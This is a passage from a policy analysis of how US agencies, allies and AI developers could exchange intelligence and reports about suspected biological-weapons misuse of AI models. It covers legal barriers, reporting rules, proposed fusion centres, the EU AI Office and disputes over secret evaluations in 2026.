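Even if the agency's reasons are classified, it can send the company an unclassified reply. They could agree in advance on a few answers, such as "no concern", "insufficient information", "keep your restrictions" and "send anything further". Even a short answer reveals something, however. If the agency always wrote "no concern" about harmless users and didn't reply about the others, the company could infer which users the agency suspected.

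### Legal obstacles

The main privacy law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which forbids companies that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing their contents, with some exceptions. Congress wrote it for email and remote computing. Courts have not settled how far it covers chatbot conversations, so a cautious lawyer will assume that it applies.

The Act treats customer records, such as names and login addresses, differently from the contents of messages. A company may give those records to almost anyone except a government body, so it can more easily identify a suspicious customer to a rival company than to the FBI. It may give both records and contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's test of imminent harm closely resembles this exception.

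Other exceptions may fit biological cases better. A company may disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property, which could cover disclosures about a reseller that uses fake accounts. It may also disclose with the user's consent, and a court might accept terms of service that clearly warn users about referrals as consent. A company that wants to refer biological cases should therefore add that warning to its terms before a case arises.

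The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government but not by private companies acting for themselves. If an agency asks a developer to search a particular user's conversations, the developer may become the government's agent and need a warrant. A general list of warning signs, like the one Anthropic received for nuclear topics, is safer because the developer decides whether and how to use it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have been more permissive in similar cases. A developer can avoid much of this problem by having a person read a conversation before reporting it to the government.

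These limits matter most for users in the United States, because the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners abroad. The users in Anthropic's cases seem to have been foreigners abroad.

Export controls restrict the transfer of non-public technical information about making listed pathogens and toxins. They rarely prevent a company from reporting suspected misuse to an American agency. Telling an allied government or a competitor with foreign staff may require a licence, so a referral to them should describe the concern without repeating the technical content. A report may also incriminate the developer if its model gave controlled information to a user abroad, which might have been an unlawful export. The Commerce Department treats companies more leniently if they disclose violations themselves, but this does little to reassure a company that is unsure whether it has committed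 one.

Competition law can apply when rival companies share information. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a warning about a fraudulent reseller is unlikely to violate it, but agreeing to refuse a customer could look like a boycott, and discussing unreleased models could reveal commercial plans. In 2014 the two federal competition agencies said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns if properly designed. They have issued no equivalent statement for biological misuse, and in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies should exchange facts and then decide separately whom to ban.

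### What the 2015 cyber law did

Companies faced similar obstacles when they wanted to share information about hackers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created a safe harbour, a legal promise that a company sharing specified information in good faith will not be penalised for it. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) lists an exemption from antitrust law, protection for legally privileged and commercial information, and precedence over state laws. The Act also permits sharing "notwithstanding" any other law, so the Stored Communications Act does not stop companies from sharing the information that the 2015 Act covers.

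*Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (Geltzer, 2025) explains that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also requires officials to issue procedures for sharing classified and unclassified indicators of cyber threats with companies. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million unclassified indicators and defensive measures with private entities, 40 times as many as in 2017. These figures don't measure how many attacks the indicators stopped.

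The Act's future is uncertain. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that it now runs only to December 11, 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but a vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed in July. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) says the main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who wants to address free-speech concerns. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) says Democrats are about to take control of both chambers, which makes the defence bill's prospects harder to predict.

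According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026), the law's lapse in 2025 seems to have had little effect on sharing. Companies had ten years of practice and could reasonably expect Congress to restore the law, as it did. Companies using a new channel for biological reports would have no such experience or expectation.

The Act does little to help companies report biological misuse because it defines threats as attacks on information systems. A method for defeating a model's safeguards might qualify, but a scientist's questions about a virus would not. Adding the word "biological" to the definition wouldn't be enough, because cyber and biological reports depend on different information. A cyber indicator is often the address of a hostile computer or the signature of a malicious file. The Act tells companies to remove personal information that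 isn't directly related to the threat, but in a biological referral the agency mostly wants to know who the person is.

A biological equivalent would therefore have to define which conversations a company may share and name the office that receives them. It would also need to override the Stored Communications Act for those conversations only, and limit how long officials can keep them and what they can use them for. Congress could require companies to first send a summary that doesn't name the user, and to identify the user only if the office asks and a judge or senior official approves. Without a name, the office might miss someone already known to an agency, but that seems an acceptable risk for users in the United States when nobody is in immediate danger. The safe harbour should not cover a company that knowingly makes a false accusation or that refers users without reading their conversations.

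### Sharing between developers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a private agreement that its member companies signed in March 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, told Congress in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, a list that does not include xAI.

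The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* uses "threats" to mean attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, while its capabilities of concern include those related to biological weapons. A warning about a reseller that evades regional blocks would probably count as threat information, but one about a paying customer with an alarming research plan does not clearly fit either category. The forum says members have shared information under the agreement, but it gives no count of biological cases.

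Sharing with governments is less formal. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) wrote that a developer may voluntarily tell an agency about an emerging threat, and called for clearer frameworks and legal protections. Developers would benefit from those protections, but the law does have gaps.

### Mandatory reporting

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most capable AI models to report critical safety incidents. It generally covers misuse by a customer only after a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The other rules that people cite as templates would also do little in a case like the grant application.

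| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Deadline | Would it cover the blocked grant application? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Almost certainly not, because no harm had occurred |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in effect | 72 hours | Probably not |
| Federal AI incident reporting bill | Introduced in the House in June | Seven days | Possibly, depending on how Congress defines an incident |
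| Federal cyber incident law of 2022 | Final rule under White House review | 72 hours | No, because it covers cyber attacks on critical infrastructure |

DonanımHaber's *Wall Street Journal*, a Turkish summary of the July investigation, describes the House bill as requiring companies to report to the Commerce Department security incidents related to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. Even if Congress passes the bill, the requirement may be slow to take effect. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the 2022 cyber law still had no final rule more than four years after enactment, partly because industry objected to its scope and cost.

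Federal law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse images to a national clearinghouse, although the services do not have to search for them. These images are illegal in themselves, so a reviewer can usually recognise what to report. But a question about a virus is almost never illegal, so a law requiring companies to report suspected biological misuse would leave them to guess what the government considers suspicious.

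Requiring companies to report the suspected misuse they find gives them a reason to search for it less. They could review fewer conversations or sell more access with zero data retention. If Congress responded by ordering companies to search, courts might treat those searches as government searches.

The voluntary system has the opposite weakness, because a company can keep quiet about almost anything. A narrow reporting duty would be better than either. Congress could require a report only when a trained reviewer has read the conversations and the company has restricted the account over suspected weapons work. The duty would need careful drafting, since a company could avoid it by citing a regional violation as the reason for the restriction. Anthropic cited such a violation with the toxin researchers, though it did so honestly.

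### Weak reports, wrong suspects and silence

Companies that risk punishment for reporting too little but not for reporting too much have reason to file many reports, as banks do. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank got a response from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports.

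AI companies could similarly flood the government with reports. Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, nearly all of them presumably for reasons unrelated to biology. If a new law led it to report one in every thousand bans, it would send about 2,900 reports a year. If each took two working days to review, they would occupy 26 analysts full-time, and Anthropic is only one company. To improve the reports, the office receiving them could publish examples of good and bad ones and tell each company what share of its reports proved useful.

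A mistaken report may badly harm an innocent researcher. In 2004 emergency workers in Buffalo noticed laboratory equipment in the home of Steve Kurtz, an artist whose wife had just died of heart failure. The FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. His bacteria were harmless and he used them in exhibitions, but prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them. A judge did not dismiss the case until 2008. An AI company has even less evidence than those emergency workers had, because it sees only text. Scientists who live under an authoritarian government may also be in danger from their own state, and Anthropic cited the risk of harm to them as a reason for not naming them.

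Clearing a suspect does not help much if nobody tells the company. In 2021 Google flagged a San Francisco father who had photographed his son's infection for a doctor. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore his account. A referral agreement should oblige the agency to tell the company when it has cleared someone, and oblige the company to reconsider its ban and correct any warning it sent to competitors.

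Without replies, a company also can't learn which of its suspicions were right. Its reviewers may spend years referring the same kind of harmless virologist, or stop referring the users an agency most wants to hear about. A permanent centre like the one Hersman proposes could send replies routinely, but an agency could start now with the referrals it already receives. Once a quarter, it could tell each company how many of its referrals had been useful and which details were missing.

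## Choosing the body that runs the exchange

One official could write those quarterly replies in a few days. Deciding where she should work is harder. At an intelligence agency, she could check a suspect's name against secret files but might never have seen how a developer tests a model. If she worked at a civilian testing institute instead, she would know the models and the people who build them, but she would have to ask another agency about the suspect.

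A developer that wanted everything the US government knows about biological weapons might have to approach five departments as well as the intelligence agencies. If five developers each made an agreement with all six parties, counting the intelligence agencies as one, there would be 30 agreements. If a single office made one agreement with each developer and each government party, there would be 11. The agency that produced a secret would normally still have to approve its release, so some negotiations would remain.

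### Five candidates

The ratings below are judgements, based mainly on how comparable American bodies work now.

| Candidate | Access to intelligence | Biological expertise | Access to models | Speed | Companies' trust | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian testing institute with agency experts attached | Only what the experts' agencies allow | Moderate, partly borrowed | Good, by voluntary agreement | Fast for open tests, slower for secret ones | Fairly high | Weak |
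| Intelligence or defence agency | Best | Good in a few offices, thin elsewhere | Limited, mostly through contracts | Fast internally, slow to release findings | Low | Strong over secrets, weak over companies |
| New joint centre | Good if agencies cooperate | None until it recruits | Good if companies help to run it | Slow to start | Potentially high | Depends on Congress |
| National laboratory | Good on the subjects it works on | Best for practical work | By contract | Moderate | Fairly high | Can do the work but not decide what follows |
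| Cleared independent evaluator | Only what a sponsor shows it | Varies widely | Good, where developers already use it | Fast once it has clearances | High, depending on who pays | None beyond its contracts |

Developers already let civilian institutes test unreleased models voluntarily, but they can stop. The Next Web describes CAISI's leverage as reputational and political, since a company that refuses testing invites regulation. It adds that the administration's preference for light regulation makes this threat less credible. CAISI's other weakness is that it borrows its experts on secret threats from other agencies. Those agencies decide what the experts may reveal, and an agency with only three suitable biologists may not want to lend its best one.

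An intelligence agency already has the classified information, but companies have recent reasons to be wary of the national security side of government. On June 12, 2026, according to Hersman, the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying that officials had reacted to a narrow way around its safeguards. It restored both models 18 days later, after reaching an agreement with the government. After this episode, a developer may hesitate to volunteer its model's most alarming answers. Agencies also differ in expertise. The NSA, which leads classified cyber testing, intercepts communications and protects secret networks, while the Defense Threat Reduction Agency knows far more about biological weapons.

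A national laboratory is probably the best place for the technical work, because it has cleared biologists, secure computers and officials used to reviewing what may leave the site. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommended in 2025 that CAISI and the laboratories "continue their work" on evaluations that use classified datasets to measure chemical and biological risks. The wording suggests that some of this work had already begun, under a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments, but CSET gives no details. However, a laboratory works for whoever funds the project and has no authority to order a developer to change a model. Some laboratories also use developers' models for their own research, as Los Alamos does with OpenAI's, which could make them reluctant to annoy a supplier.

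Independent evaluators such as SecureBio already test unreleased models for developers. A few larger organisations also have cleared staff and premises. RAND and MITRE run research centres for the US government, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory does classified work and employs biologists. Such an evaluator could test rival companies' models without passing commercial secrets between them. It would still need an agency to supply the intelligence, and its independence would depend on who pays it. An evaluator paid by the developer may worry about losing a customer, while the developer may regard one paid by the agency as part of the agency.

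### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

In July 2026 Hersman proposed a new joint centre, the AI Threat Fusion Center. She argues that no existing body combines the legal authority, classified computers and highly cleared staff that the work requires. CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum can share unclassified warnings, and she would leave that to them.

The centre would exchange companies' confidential information and classified threat data every day. Its analysts would combine the two into risk assessments, and it would run classified evaluations with other agencies. It would give companies a consistent way to report suspicious behaviour. It would also pass on warnings in a crisis and judge whether publishing particular research would be dangerous. Hersman also wants the centre's security assessments to check whether an adversary could manipulate a model or its classifiers.

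A small core of cleared experts would do most of this work, and others would get one-time access to classified information when needed. Companies and the government would share the costs and the staffing, partly because the government cannot match industry salaries. Employees might serve for a limited period, as military reservists do, and the centre would exchange staff with the Defense Department and other agencies. Hersman suggests encouraging companies to contribute by offering them relief from some legal liability and protection from export-control penalties.

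Companies would also help to govern the centre, so that they and the government would both share information and benefit. Shared governance might make companies more willing to take part, but it would give today's largest developers influence over a service that their smaller competitors need. If these developers had a say in admissions, they could keep out a new company or one that publishes its model weights. Government members should therefore decide who may join and what intelligence they see, and company members should only advise on whether the centre's warnings are usable.

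Hersman would have companies share only information such as suspicious patterns, dangerous prompts and answers, test findings and signs of foreign misuse, while withholding proprietary information and user logs that identify people. This protects customers but would also stop the centre from noticing that the same person had approached three developers. One remedy is for each company to convert details such as payment-card numbers into codes using a shared secret key. The centre could then see that two reports concerned the same card without learning the number. Someone outside the centre would have to hold the key, because anyone with both the key and the codes could work out the numbers by trying every possibility.

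### Firewalls and the counterterrorism precedent

The proposal includes rules to stop anyone from using the shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement. The centre would also stay separate from foreign intelligence collection and domestic policing. Without such rules, a company's lawyers may tell it to send nothing that could later become evidence against it.

An absolute firewall would be a mistake, because the centre would have to tell the FBI if a company's report showed that someone was about to release a pathogen. A better rule would stop regulators from using a good-faith report against the company that sent it, but let officials act against a dangerous user under the usual legal limits. It should also specify what happens when a report reveals that the company itself broke the law. Otherwise a developer could disclose a serious violation to the centre first and claim that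 regulators may no longer punish it.

Hersman uses the National Counterterrorism Center as a model. Congress gave the centre a legal basis in 2004, after the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 found that agencies had failed to combine what they knew. The centre works under the director of national intelligence and brings together analysts from agencies such as the CIA and FBI, but it doesn't run operations. Hersman likes its codified oversight, its legal authority to protect information about Americans, and its ability to bring technical agencies and analysts together.

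The precedent also shows that putting information in one place doesn't guarantee that anyone will connect it. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker warned the US embassy in Abuja about his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab. American intelligence had separately picked up talk of a Nigerian preparing for an attack. Analysts at the centre could see both reports, but nobody linked them before Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day.

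Firewalls also may not last. In 2012 the attorney general approved rules that let the centre keep certain records on Americans with no known link to terrorism for up to five years instead of 180 days. Companies would be safer with limits that only Congress could change. Private companies have never helped govern the counterterrorism centre, so its history doesn't show whether that part of Hersman's plan would work.

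### Why begin with biology

Hersman would start with biological risks because there is relative consensus that they are coming and because existing arrangements suit them least. Known cases of biological misuse are rare, the same research can serve peaceful or harmful ends, and the relevant intelligence is unusually sensitive. Cyber attacks, by contrast, are common, the path from a model's capability to its misuse is clear, and companies have established ways to share warnings about them. The centre would add other subjects once it was running.

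Because cases are rare, it is also hard to keep a centre busy. If five developers each referred two biological cases a month and each case took two working days, the casework would occupy about one analyst. The centre would need more people for classified evaluations and risk assessments, but that work comes in bursts around model releases. Hersman may still be right to begin with a centre, since a group that improvises its procedures during an epidemic will probably do so badly. For quiet periods, she recommends exercises in which officials and company staff practise routine exchanges and simulated crises.

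### Three proposals that rely more on existing bodies

In *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino propose that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence bring together information on AI risk. The office would collect classified intelligence, while CAISI would gather companies' reports and the results of outside tests. The office would then send warnings to federal agencies and industry at the classification level each could receive.

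Rosen and Covino also want Congress to strengthen CAISI by giving it a basis in law and at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its reported funding for 2026. They think CAISI's agreements seem to cover only models that companies plan to release, so the most powerful models might stay inside a company, untested by the government. They propose extending testing to these internal models and creating a federal scheme to accredit independent evaluators. A reserve of experts who already hold clearances would avoid months of waiting when an agency suddenly needs a biologist.

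CSET's approach is the lightest, since it argues that agencies can take many useful steps with the powers and money they already have. The Frontier Model Forum could be the companies' point of contact with national security agencies, and CAISI and the national laboratories would handle chemical and biological evaluations. CSET also mentions a more ambitious option, an information-sharing centre for the AI industry like those that banks and electricity companies have for cyber threats. CSET accepts that some intelligence would be too revealing to share.

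*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, proposes making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. A working group under the White House's science office and the National Security Council would coordinate the other agencies and report regularly to Congress. Egan and colleagues say that voluntary information-sharing already faces hurdles and will probably become inadequate as openness gets more expensive for companies. They therefore want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case the voluntary system fails.

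All three plans include CAISI, but they disagree mainly over whether it or the intelligence director should lead. The director has easier access to secrets. But Gabbard's June 2026 announcement about foreign laboratories, which bypassed the usual review, shows the risk of putting biological assessments close to a political appointee. Developers have more reason to trust CAISI, though under the CNAS plan it would have to get information out of agencies that are older, richer and more secretive.

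The CNAS plan to compel companies to cooperate is the most valuable idea in the three. A company has the most reason to leave a voluntary scheme when it expects its next model to fail a test, which is also when the government most needs its cooperation.

### The case against another body

Few people have a clearance and know both biological weapons and AI, so a new centre would have to recruit many of its staff from the agencies and laboratories it was supposed to help. It would also hold several companies' confidential findings and the government's secrets in one place, which would attract foreign spies.

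The fusion centres that American states and cities set up after 2001 to share information about terrorism are an unflattering precedent. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee reviewed more than 600 of their reports and could not identify one that had helped to disrupt an active terrorist plot. The Department of Homeland Security's estimates of its spending on the centres ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. The department disputed the findings, and the centres also dealt with ordinary crime. Even so, staff with little to report may feel they have to report something.

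A centre can also be closed. In 2025, Gabbard dismantled the national counterproliferation centre, even though Congress had provided for it by law in 2004. The same reorganisation broke up the centre that combined intelligence on cyber threats.

Hersman's best reply is that existing bodies have had time to build a channel for biological intelligence, but there is little public sign that they have. She also warns against centralising everything, and would limit her centre to what other bodies can't do. The objection about delay is weaker than it sounds, because President George W. Bush announced a forerunner of the counterterrorism centre in January 2003 and it opened that May, with staff on loan from other agencies.

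The government could first run a cheaper pilot to find out whether a new centre is necessary. An intelligence officer and two cleared biologists could work with CAISI for six months on one narrow subject, testing one developer's model at a national laboratory. The officer would need authority, agreed in advance, to release certain kinds of finding without asking her agency each time. If the developer got useful answers within a few weeks, the government could add companies and subjects. If other agencies refused to share information or took months to approve the release of a single sentence, that would be good evidence for a centre with its own powers from Congress.

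### What NSPM-11 asked for

The White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11, 2026) gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, running joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and helping to vet staff.

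President Trump asked for the partnerships "to help secure America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", including against people who copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A biosecurity team would want them for a different purpose, but an agency could meet the deadline by warning a developer about hackers. The unclassified text never mentions biology, and its list of recipients leaves out the commerce secretary, who is responsible for CAISI, and the health secretary. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may cover more.

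Two other provisions of NSPM-11 might help. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but officials can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons that include testing and threat intelligence sharing. A developer in a dispute with the Defense Department could therefore keep receiving warnings if an official granted a written waiver. The memorandum also requires officials to start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts, much as Rosen and Covino had suggested, but it doesn't require the experts to have clearances or any of them to be biologists.

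It is unclear from the public record whether agencies formed the partnerships by October 3. AI policy announcements in October, November and early December do not appear to identify any. Agencies could have formed some privately, since they would have reason to keep quiet about partnerships that protect companies from foreign spies.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred name for AI), which is not legally binding. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies agreed to voluntary standards and to independent auditors who check whether their systems work as intended. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*,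 citing Bloomberg, adds that the accord supports precautions against biological and chemical threats.

On October 4, Trump named the leaders of his Super Intelligence Force, including Jay Clayton as chair. According to Hindustan Times, its charter proposes studying whether the law should require developers to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no authority from Congress.

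At its first official meeting, on October 15, the Force adopted the charter and commissioned a report from the president's outside science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists biosecurity and research with both peaceful and harmful uses among the report's three subjects. The Force has 120 days from that meeting, until February 12, 2027, to make recommendations. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

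The Force has been more active on incidents in which models misbehave or intruders break in. Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, is designing a process for companies to report them. The day after the October meeting, NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). These efforts may help when someone breaks into a biology model, but it isn't clear that a paying customer asking it how to make a virus more dangerous counts as an incident.

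In October the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification. By November 12 they were instead urging agencies to limit companies' legal liability over cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to Shorouk News, which cites an unnamed official's account of a closed meeting. This is advice to agencies and falls well short of a safe harbour in law.

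The Force is also closely tied to law enforcement, which is what Hersman's firewalls are meant to prevent. One of its three vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which within days of the accord had prepared the way for legal action against AI companies. The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which includes the FBI and organises criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, this task force will also be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. It is reasonable for a government to coordinate prosecutions, but a company could fairly ask who else will read a report it sends to the Force.

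On December 3 the companies that had signed the accord met officials and agreed on deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to have its own staff team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

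Such an auditor could become a cleared independent evaluator, but not quickly. If it starts without clearances on December 31 and finds a sponsor the same day, its staff would, at average waiting times, receive Secret clearances in mid-July and Top Secret ones at the end of August.

Developers could also set up their own body. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. RAND has described a version of self-regulation in which the government contributes intelligence and technical expertise. An industry body could agree on a common format for reports and check that members follow it. It could not issue clearances or declassify anything, so it would need a government partner to share classified intelligence, the most important part of the exchange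 here.

By early December, the US government had commissioned a study that covers biosecurity, published voluntary practices for incidents, and agreed on dates for audits. It had not announced a standing channel for giving developers intelligence about biological weapons.

### Governments without large intelligence services

Most governments will never have spies inside foreign weapons programmes, but they do know their own laboratories. A health or research ministry can look up whether it licensed a facility or approved or funded a project, so it might clear a vaccine researcher in a day. An American agency checking from abroad could take weeks and still get it wrong. A smaller country can therefore help simply by naming one office to answer such questions from developers and allies.

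A small country can also test models whose weights anyone may download, using published tests and its own computers. If developers won't give it an unreleased model, several governments could share a team. Five countries that each paid for two specialists would have a team of ten, and a developer would have only one agreement to negotiate.

Countries could exchange threat information through the Australia Group, in which about 40 countries and the European Union coordinate export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Members already share information about attempts to acquire these items. The group was not designed to assess AI models, but its members could ask one another which kinds of expertise suspicious buyers seem to lack.

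A government that depends on a larger ally should usually ask for a conclusion rather than the evidence. It could ask whether a model does better than freely available ones on problems that have stopped real programmes. The ally can answer that more easily than a request for the underlying reports. The smaller government should keep running its own tests in case the ally stops answering. In March 2025, for example, the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week during an argument over peace talks.

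### What the EU AI Office can obtain

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal power over developers that CAISI lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to source code. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since August 2026.

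Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Signatories to the Act's code of practice must always examine four categories of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also give the Office a report on each new model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused, although the Act still applies to it.

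The Office is much weaker on intelligence. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the EU's own intelligence analysis centre depends largely on what national services choose to send it. Commission officials can get clearances, and a 2007 agreement sets rules for protecting classified information that the EU and the United States exchange. None of this obliges France or the United States to share its knowledge of a weapons programme with the Office. In practice, the Office would need a member state's biodefence experts to interpret the results it collects using its legal powers.

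A developer could also end up with conflicting duties. If a US agency gives it a classified warning about a model, American law forbids it to pass the warning to the Office, while European law requires it to assess and document the model's serious risks. The simplest solution is for the agency to write an unclassified version and state that the developer may share it with the Office. If the agency refuses, the developer can strengthen its safeguards and report the change, but it can't properly explain why it made it.

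### How far allies can share

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share a great deal of intelligence as the Five Eyes. All except New Zealand also cooperate on research into chemical and biological defence. Markings on a shared report show which countries' officials may read it, and a recipient normally has to ask the originating country before passing it on.

These conditions make it hard for even the closest allies to involve companies. Before Google DeepMind's biosecurity staff in London can see an American report that would help them, the United States must agree to give it to Britain and to let Britain show it to a private company. The British government must also clear the staff. If British testers use the report to write a question for a model, they may need American permission to share even the model's score with the EU AI Office.

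Hersman thinks a fully joint centre would take too long to negotiate. She would start with existing links, such as the one between CAISI and UK AISI, and perhaps bring in the other Five Eyes countries later. Rosen and Covino also recommend more joint testing and staff exchanges between the two institutes. The institutes can share unclassified methods, harmless proxy tasks and software for running tests fairly freely, but they may need an export licence to share a model's dangerous answers.

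NSPM-11 tells the secretary of state to develop a strategy for sharing intelligence findings with allies, but those findings concern threats from foreign AI. Governments would have to use older channels to share evidence about where a foreign biological programme got stuck. Hersman also warns that the United States and Britain know far more about these matters than most other countries, and expects the gap to widen because few foreign governments can test the leading models. The two governments could narrow it a little by agreeing, before a joint test begins, which results they will release to other allies and how soon.

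## Overseeing an assessment whose evidence is secret

An ally that receives only the result of a joint test has to trust the people who ran it, and so does almost everyone in the testers' own country. Rodriguez and colleagues corrected the first interpretation of the 2025 laboratory trial, but if an agency makes a similar mistake in a classified evaluation, hardly anyone will be able to notice.

The developer may also have to act on a finding that it can't examine. If its engineers could see the test, they might notice at once that the testers had confused two versions of the model. But officials can't simply defer to the company, because it earns money from the model. An overseer has to check whether the agency has cleared a dangerous model as well as whether it has restricted a harmless one. Officials might also misuse a sound finding, for example to put pressure on a company in a contract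 dispute.

### The case for secrecy

Suppose an agency tests five models and finds that only one can solve the laboratory problem that stopped a hostile group. If the agency publishes the scores, the group learns which model to use. Without the agency's expert scoring, the group would have to try all five and judge the answers itself, and people who lack expertise often can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Even a reassuring result can help attackers, because they learn which approaches to abandon.

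Results about safeguards are riskier to disclose. A report that a filter misses one kind of request is useful to attackers until the developer fixes it. If the weakness is in a model whose weights anyone can download, the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded, so the report stays useful indefinitely.

Publishing the test would let developers train a model to pass it, and foreign services could study the questions to learn what the government knows. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) objects to the secrecy of the government's cyber testing but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits officials can detect. Officials who are unsure whether to publish also have good reason to wait, because they can't take back what they publish.

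These arguments for secrecy are strong for test questions, detailed answers and unfixed weaknesses. They are weaker for overall scores, because developers and outside evaluators already publish how well models do on expert virology questions. They hardly apply to the assessment process, because a hostile scientist gains nothing from learning how many models an agency tested last year or whether the developers had a chance to reply.

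### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Several disputes in 2026 showed how the US government uses its powers over AI developers when much of its reasoning is not public. None was mainly about biology, but a biological assessment would involve the same companies and some of the same departments.

On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and barred its products from his department's contracts, after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people might die if a model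 refused to cooperate during a real operation. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI policy.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers risks from "any person", while the law in the California case concerns adversaries. The majority thought the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term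 and was unrelated to its advocacy.

The two courts had the same facts but disagreed about the government's motive. The California injunction and the Washington ruling both stand, so the department can still exclude Anthropic under the second law. Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 13, 2026).

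### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June, soon after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued testing models internally. Officials had also made it take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

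Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of testing. A White House spokeswoman said Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans while promoting innovation. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its powers.

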